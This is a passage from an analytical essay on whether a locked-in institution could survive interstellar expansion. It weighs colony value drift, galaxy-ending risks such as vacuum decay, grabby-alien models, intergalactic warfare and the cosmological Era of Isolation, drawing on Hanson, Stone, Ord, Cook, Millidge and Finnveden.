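If the institution only wanted to survive, it could settle a few neighbouring solar systems, with messages taking a few years to travel between them. If it instead spread across the Milky Way, a message would take about 100,000 years to cross its territory. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in could survive even this. If every expedition set out with stable values, every colony would keep the original values. Colonies might develop different methods, but when they met they could settle their differences by rules the founders had fixed in advance and each colony had preserved perfectly.

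For an institution with complex goals, "AGI and Lock-in" tentatively favours a central authority that interprets those goals for everyone, so that separate systems don't drift into conflict. Distant colonies would lose this safeguard because they could not wait for the authority's rulings. Rules for settling differences would help only if both sides still accepted them, and a colony whose values had drifted might not.

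*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a very different expansion, in which colonists have varied or changeable values, colonies choose their own strategies, and whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches *N* "seeds" towards other stars, of which one in *A* survives the trip. At the leading edge, where nearly every star is still unclaimed, each colony therefore founds *N*/*A* new ones on average.

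If that ratio is above 1, the colonies at the edge are multiplying. Some of them could give up part of that growth to launch sooner or travel farther, and their descendants would pull ahead. This would continue until no surplus growth was left to trade for speed. At a stable leading edge, colonists therefore move as fast as they can sustain, and those who want to use a star for anything other than expansion fall behind. On average, only one seed from each colony at that edge survives to found another.

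Hanson says this follows from his assumptions, which he calls reasonable but not the only reasonable ones. A locked-in order would try to make most of them false. If every seed carries the same values, selection cannot favour some values over others. Hanson thinks nobody could easily enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, but loyal seeds would obey an agreed division of the stars without enforcement. They could also race to the frontier first and pursue their other goals later, since the instructions for this would add almost no weight to a seed.

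The dispute therefore depends on how often copying fails. If each new colony had a one-in-a-million chance of starting with corrupted values, an expansion that founded a billion colonies would produce about a thousand corrupted ones. The faithful majority could quickly correct them on Earth, but across interstellar distances a corrupted colony could send out its own seeds before anyone knew. If its new values favoured faster expansion, selection would favour its descendants.

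Longer journeys would reduce this danger. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, which gives selection time to work. In a long-range model, a civilization settles the universe in only a few generations. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". A dominant institution would provide that coordination if it existed before the first ships left and controlled every departure.

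### When one colony can destroy them all

Spreading into space protects against local disasters, but Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that it increases the danger from disasters that spread. Stone's examples include self-replicating weapons, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact) and vacuum decay, a shift of space to a lower-energy state that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If any independent star system could start such a disaster, even a tiny chance per system would make one nearly certain given enough systems and time.

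Ord gave a simple model of the trade-off in a comment on Stone's post. Suppose each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. As long as one planet survives, it can resettle the others. The total risk per century is about 10 per cent with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. The risk is lowest with about six planets, at roughly 7 in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is about 63 per cent. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern doesn't depend on these exact values.

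By the same arithmetic, an order in space looks very hard to sustain for a trillion years. With 100 billion settled systems, a 90 per cent chance of survival would require each system to have less than about a 1 in 10²² chance per century of starting a galaxy-wide disaster. Ord notes that the actual risk has to be this low, but nobody needs to be that confident that it is.

Stone concludes that an expanding civilization would need a system of governance that could

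- spread at least as fast as the settlers,
- resist every attempt to overthrow, manipulate or evade it,
- know every possible route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering,
- observe any activity along those routes,
- stop anyone from completing them, and
- find emerging alien civilizations and either absorb or cooperate with them.

He says the third, fourth and fifth requirements "basically describe God" and acknowledges that the proposal sounds very authoritarian. Much of the list describes something like a dominant institution that spans the galaxy. A civilization might need such an institution for safety even if it did not want lock-in.

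Finnveden replied that interstellar travel probably would not doom the future. He expected people to find a solution if the danger were predictable, and endorsed another commenter's suggestion of sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything forbidden. He argued that interstellar colonization is slow and difficult enough that very capable AI would probably come first and, if people solve alignment, have plenty of time to work on the problem. He also doubted that self-replicating machines could destroy an advanced civilization, because it could watch for them and destroy them early.

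The monitors would make star systems less independent, which weakens the assumption Stone's calculation depends on. If every system runs the same trustworthy AI, the risks no longer multiply as they would among a hundred billion separate governments. But as Ord notes, even perfectly coordinated settlements could still have accidents, and more settlements mean more chances for one.

### Could anyone trigger vacuum decay?

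Finnveden was especially concerned about vacuum decay, but he objected to the 50 per cent probability that Stone gave it. That figure drew on a survey about whether decay is possible in principle, which is a separate question from whether anyone could cause it.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists and received 20 replies. Riedel, who co-wrote "AGI and Lock-in", worked on the survey. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that the present vacuum is metastable, meaning that it could decay to a lower-energy state. They then estimated the chance that, if it is metastable, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably induce decay. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, and five answered between 90 and 100 per cent. This split is more informative than the paper's reported average of 18.8 per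 cent, which is inconsistent with the paper's own counts, since five answers of at least 90 per cent would alone bring the average of 20 replies to at least 22.5 per cent.

Some of those who answered zero argued that the hot early universe, or some violent event since, would already have triggered any decay that technology could trigger. The other group held that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone found this persuasive. Finnveden replied that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

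A later essay, *Destroying the universe*, gives a 90 per cent chance that the vacuum is metastable and about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilization could trigger its decay. One method would require less than a kilojoule of energy, but it would mean assembling a great many Higgs bosons in a precisely coordinated state within a tiny space, which seems practically impossible. The essay also argues that the universe's survival so far doesn't rule out the danger. Natural collisions between pairs of particles have reached enormous energies without disaster, but carefully arranged collisions of many particles at once have never happened naturally.

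Even a low probability of vacuum decay matters, because a locked-in order has no defence once decay begins. Colonists already travelling outwards at nearly the speed of light might escape a bubble that started behind them, but it would destroy most of what they had left behind. The order would therefore have to prevent every attempt to trigger decay, anywhere. Monitors could hardly miss the preparations if this required the resources of a whole galaxy, but a small, cheap device would be much harder to police.

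Stone has since softened several of his claims. In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, he puts the chance that galaxy-ending risks are real at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". He now leans towards thinking defenders would have the advantage in space, and he says his original plan "wasn't a very good plan". He considers shared values one of the strongest reasons to worry less, whether they come from moral agreement or from sending the same AI to every star.

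But colonies that were all alike would still share the same flaws. Stone's follow-up acknowledges that a computer virus or a dangerously persuasive idea could then cripple every colony, though distance might delay its spread.

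## Could alien civilizations end the order?

Finnveden and colleagues exempt aliens from their argument about hostile actors. A dominant institution can outnumber its opponents, ban better AI and control who leaves for space because nobody on Earth can match it. An alien civilization would have developed outside the institution's control, and might match or surpass it when the two first met.

According to "AGI and Lock-in", if technology makes it impossible to threaten occupied territory, the order can keep whatever it holds. If invasion or destruction is feasible, the paper says only that the outcome is difficult to predict.

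### The grabby aliens model

Estimates of when contact might happen draw on a model from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The model assumes that a planet must pass through several very unlikely "hard steps", possibly including the origin of life, before it produces a civilization. If each step would normally take far longer than the planet stays habitable, the chance of completing all *n* steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them.

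Earth's history gives a rough idea of *n*. On the rare planets where every step succeeds in time, the steps and the time left over all have the same average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so each should last about 5.4 billion years divided by *n* + 1. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which implies about four steps, but life appeared within roughly 0.4 billion years, which implies about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a conservative middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

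On these assumptions, humanity is surprisingly early. The smallest stars last up to 20 trillion years, and life on planets around them would have far more time to complete the hard steps. The model implies that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that some civilizations are "grabby", meaning that they expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent civilizations like ours from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. Grabby civilizations would eventually fill the universe, so their arrival sets a deadline for civilizations like ours to arise.

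The model estimates how often grabby civilizations begin by assuming that the present is a typical starting date for one. It estimates their speed from the fact that we see no sign of them. If they expanded slowly, some of the regions they altered should look large from Earth. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light that could reveal them, so few observers see one before it arrives. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilization that started a billion light-years away and spread at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 110 million years after its first light.

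With these inputs, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The result depends on a single observed date, that of humanity's appearance. A simpler alternative explanation is that planets around small stars are uninhabitable and humanity isn't early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation assumes advanced life can arise only by a path much like Earth's.

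### How long until contact?

Finnveden and colleagues write that we will probably not see another civilization for billions of years, even on assumptions that favour aliens. They rely on Tristan Cook's 2022 extension of the model. Cook starts with wide ranges for eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps, the speed of expansion and the share of civilizations that become grabby. He then weights each combination of values by how well it fits what people observe.

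In the simulated world that fits best, the median wait before anyone on Earth could see a grabby civilization is about 1.5 billion years. The chance of seeing one in the next century is about 1 in 20 million. At a steady rate, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000 over a million years and 5 per cent over 100 million years. In another of Cook's scenarios, where grabby civilizations are much rarer, the median wait is 20 billion years.

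Estimates of whether there are alien civilizations to meet depend partly on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours theories with many civilizations like ours. Cook finds that this makes it almost certain that the region we could ever affect contains many grabby civilizations. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist, which favours theories that make our situation typical. On this assumption, Cook is about 85 per cent confident that the region contains no grabby civilizations, though the conclusion reverses if planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life.

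That second result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly made the self-sampling assumption and still expected grabby aliens. Cook suggested they had made an error involving Earth's remaining habitable time. Hanson called Cook's work careful but answered the criticism in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. MacAskill's estimate falls between Cook's two results. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, he gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

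These disagreements hardly matter for an order that lasts a few million years, since even the shortest estimate is 200 million years. They matter a great deal for an order meant to last a trillion years, which would need either to have no alien civilizations within reach or to be able to survive contact with them.

An order that expands would also meet its neighbours sooner than one that doesn't. Two civilizations spreading towards each other at the same speed meet in about half the time one would take to cross the gap alone.

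### Aliens that nobody would notice

All these timings use the empty sky as evidence, but it mainly counts against aliens whose presence would be obvious. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without the galaxy-wide energy use that would make them conspicuous. If so, it makes more sense to look for small traces, and the paper mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to search images of the Moon for alien artefacts. Hanson and colleagues also allow for aliens that change their territory only subtly. Those aliens could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might detect the borders of their territory as long circular arcs in the sky.

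Nearby aliens that are hard to detect could threaten a locked-in order much earlier than distant ones. If they tolerated life on Earth but not a rival power, they might intervene as soon as the order tried to leave the solar system. However, there is no positive evidence that such aliens exist, and the hypothesis is hard to test because it predicts that we would see no sign of them.

### Lasers, projectiles and invasion fleets

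In November 2025 the researcher Beren Millidge argued that war between galaxies would strongly favour a prepared defender. He imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, in which each side controls its whole galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts his conclusion but rejects several steps in his argument.

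The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser, which gives no warning because nothing can outrun its light. Millidge supposes that an attacker could combine the output of many stars into a beam of about 10³⁵ watts. It takes about 10³² joules to blow the Earth apart, so the beam could do it in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge gives 10 microseconds, which doesn't follow from his own figures.)

The laser would be hard to aim at a target that can change course. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker, and the beam takes another 2.5 million to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit after that long. But if a habitat changed its velocity by one kilometre per second just after the light the attacker last saw had left it, it could be nearly 17 light-years from its expected position when the beam arrived. If the attacker spread the full 10³⁵ watts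 over every place the habitat might be, the beam would be less than a thousandth as intense as sunlight at the Earth.

The critique's main objection is that a laser beam spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot is about

*r* = 1.22 *λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the aperture. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, a spot 300 kilometres in radius requires an aperture about 10¹¹ metres wide, nearly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge's apertures, thousands of kilometres wide, are far too small. But the critique's figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres is far too large for its own formula. A civilization that controlled a galaxy might well manage 10¹¹ metres, so the objection makes the laser harder to build without ruling it out.

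Projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light can correct their aim on the way. But at 90 per cent of light speed, they would take nearly 280,000 years longer than light to cross from Andromeda, so a defender who saw the launch would have that long to prepare. A small sideways push will make a projectile miss, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it. According to the critique, this push would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules for a million-tonne projectile deflected at short notice. But that is only about a millionth of the 10²⁶ joules or so that the attacker would have needed to accelerate the projectile.

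An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. If it brakes with rockets, it must carry the fuel across intergalactic space, and its glowing exhaust points at the defenders for thousands of years. According to the critique, a fleet could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail to drag against the thin gas between galaxies, but the sail would also glow. Ships that survived the approach would then face defenders with all their industry nearby.

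Millidge's defender gets this safety by scattering its people and computers away from stars, into billions of habitats that keep changing course. A locked-in order might have to choose between protection from aliens and protection from its own members, because messages between the habitats could take thousands of years. That delay would weaken central control, just as it would among distant colonies.

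For lock-in, the critique's most important objection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equal. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for aliens because they might be stronger. In Cook's best-fitting world, 62 per cent of grabby civilizations would be bigger than one that started on Earth. Millidge thinks a young civilization that still depends on planets and stars could be very vulnerable to a first strike, and that the defender's advantage shrinks at shorter distances, where aim improves and warning times fall. His argument therefore applies best to an order that has already spread through a galaxy and whose enemies are far away, and gives little reason to expect that an order would survive meeting an older power soon after leaving Earth.

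### Could aliens destroy what they cannot conquer?

Millidge thinks conquest would usually cost more than it gained, but an enemy may want only to destroy. Stone argued in a 2025 post that destruction has always been easier than defence or construction. Countries took thousands of years to build, yet nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He concluded that no defence would hold at the limits of technology, and that if aliens exist there is "no long-term future". He gave a 90 per cent chance that an alien conflict, if one were possible, could end a galactic civilization.

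Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that attackers have the advantage in space. Much like Millidge, he argued that attackers have to concentrate energy on a tiny, distant target, which defenders can keep moving unpredictably. He said he wasn't very confident, since this was only one argument. Stone has since come to favour defence too.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, since nuclear weapons work so well against countries because cities stay in place, and a scattered civilization would keep moving. But moving would not protect it from vacuum decay, which Finnveden counted separately. An order could try to police its own territory, but not aliens it had never met. Stone allowed that alien civilizations might learn to deter one another or might be benevolent. If decay is possible and fairly easy to trigger, the order's survival would depend on aliens not triggering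 it.

### Lock-in without a dominant power

If defence is easier than attack, space settlement might make the coexistence of several powers permanent. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill suggests that if star systems are easy enough to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. If star systems went to whoever claimed them first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would hold nearly all resources from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could trade or give away star systems later, but the early distribution would strongly influence the final one.

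This might happen soon after AI greatly speeds up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

Such a division could satisfy Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in without meeting their conditions for a dominant institution. It would fix who held what, but each power would still have to prevent drift within its own borders. It would also leave many independent powers in space, any of which might cause a disaster that defences could not stop.

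A defensive advantage that kept aliens out would also protect a colony that had abandoned the founders' values. The dominant institution might be unable to retake such a colony, so it would have to keep its colonies loyal from the start.

### The Era of Isolation and the end of usable energy

The expansion of the universe may eventually remove the threat from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Toby Ord that predicts an "Era of Isolation" beginning in about 150 billion years. By then, space will have expanded so much that travellers can reach only the nearest few dozen galaxies. If a single institution controls all of those galaxies when the era begins, it will never meet outsiders again.

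An order that lasted a trillion years would be isolated for about 85 per cent of that time, so the danger from aliens falls almost entirely within the first 150 billion years. Even with Cook's median wait of 20 billion years, though, contact would come well before isolation began.

The forecast depends on dark energy, which is making the universe expand faster and faster. Standard cosmology assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant. If it grew quickly enough, the universe could end in a "Big Rip", in which expansion would tear apart galaxies, then stars and finally atoms. No order could survive that, but Finnveden and colleagues note that standard cosmology doesn't predict it. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported evidence that dark energy is weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. Continued weakening would make a Big Rip less likely,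 but it could delay or prevent isolation, leaving the order exposed to outsiders for longer.

Even an isolated order would eventually run out of usable energy. The longest-lived stars shine for about 20 trillion years, so an order could last a trillion years without outliving them, and it could make its supplies last longer by storing hydrogen and using it slowly. But under the second law of thermodynamics, all work leaves less energy available for further work, so the institution's machines will eventually stop.
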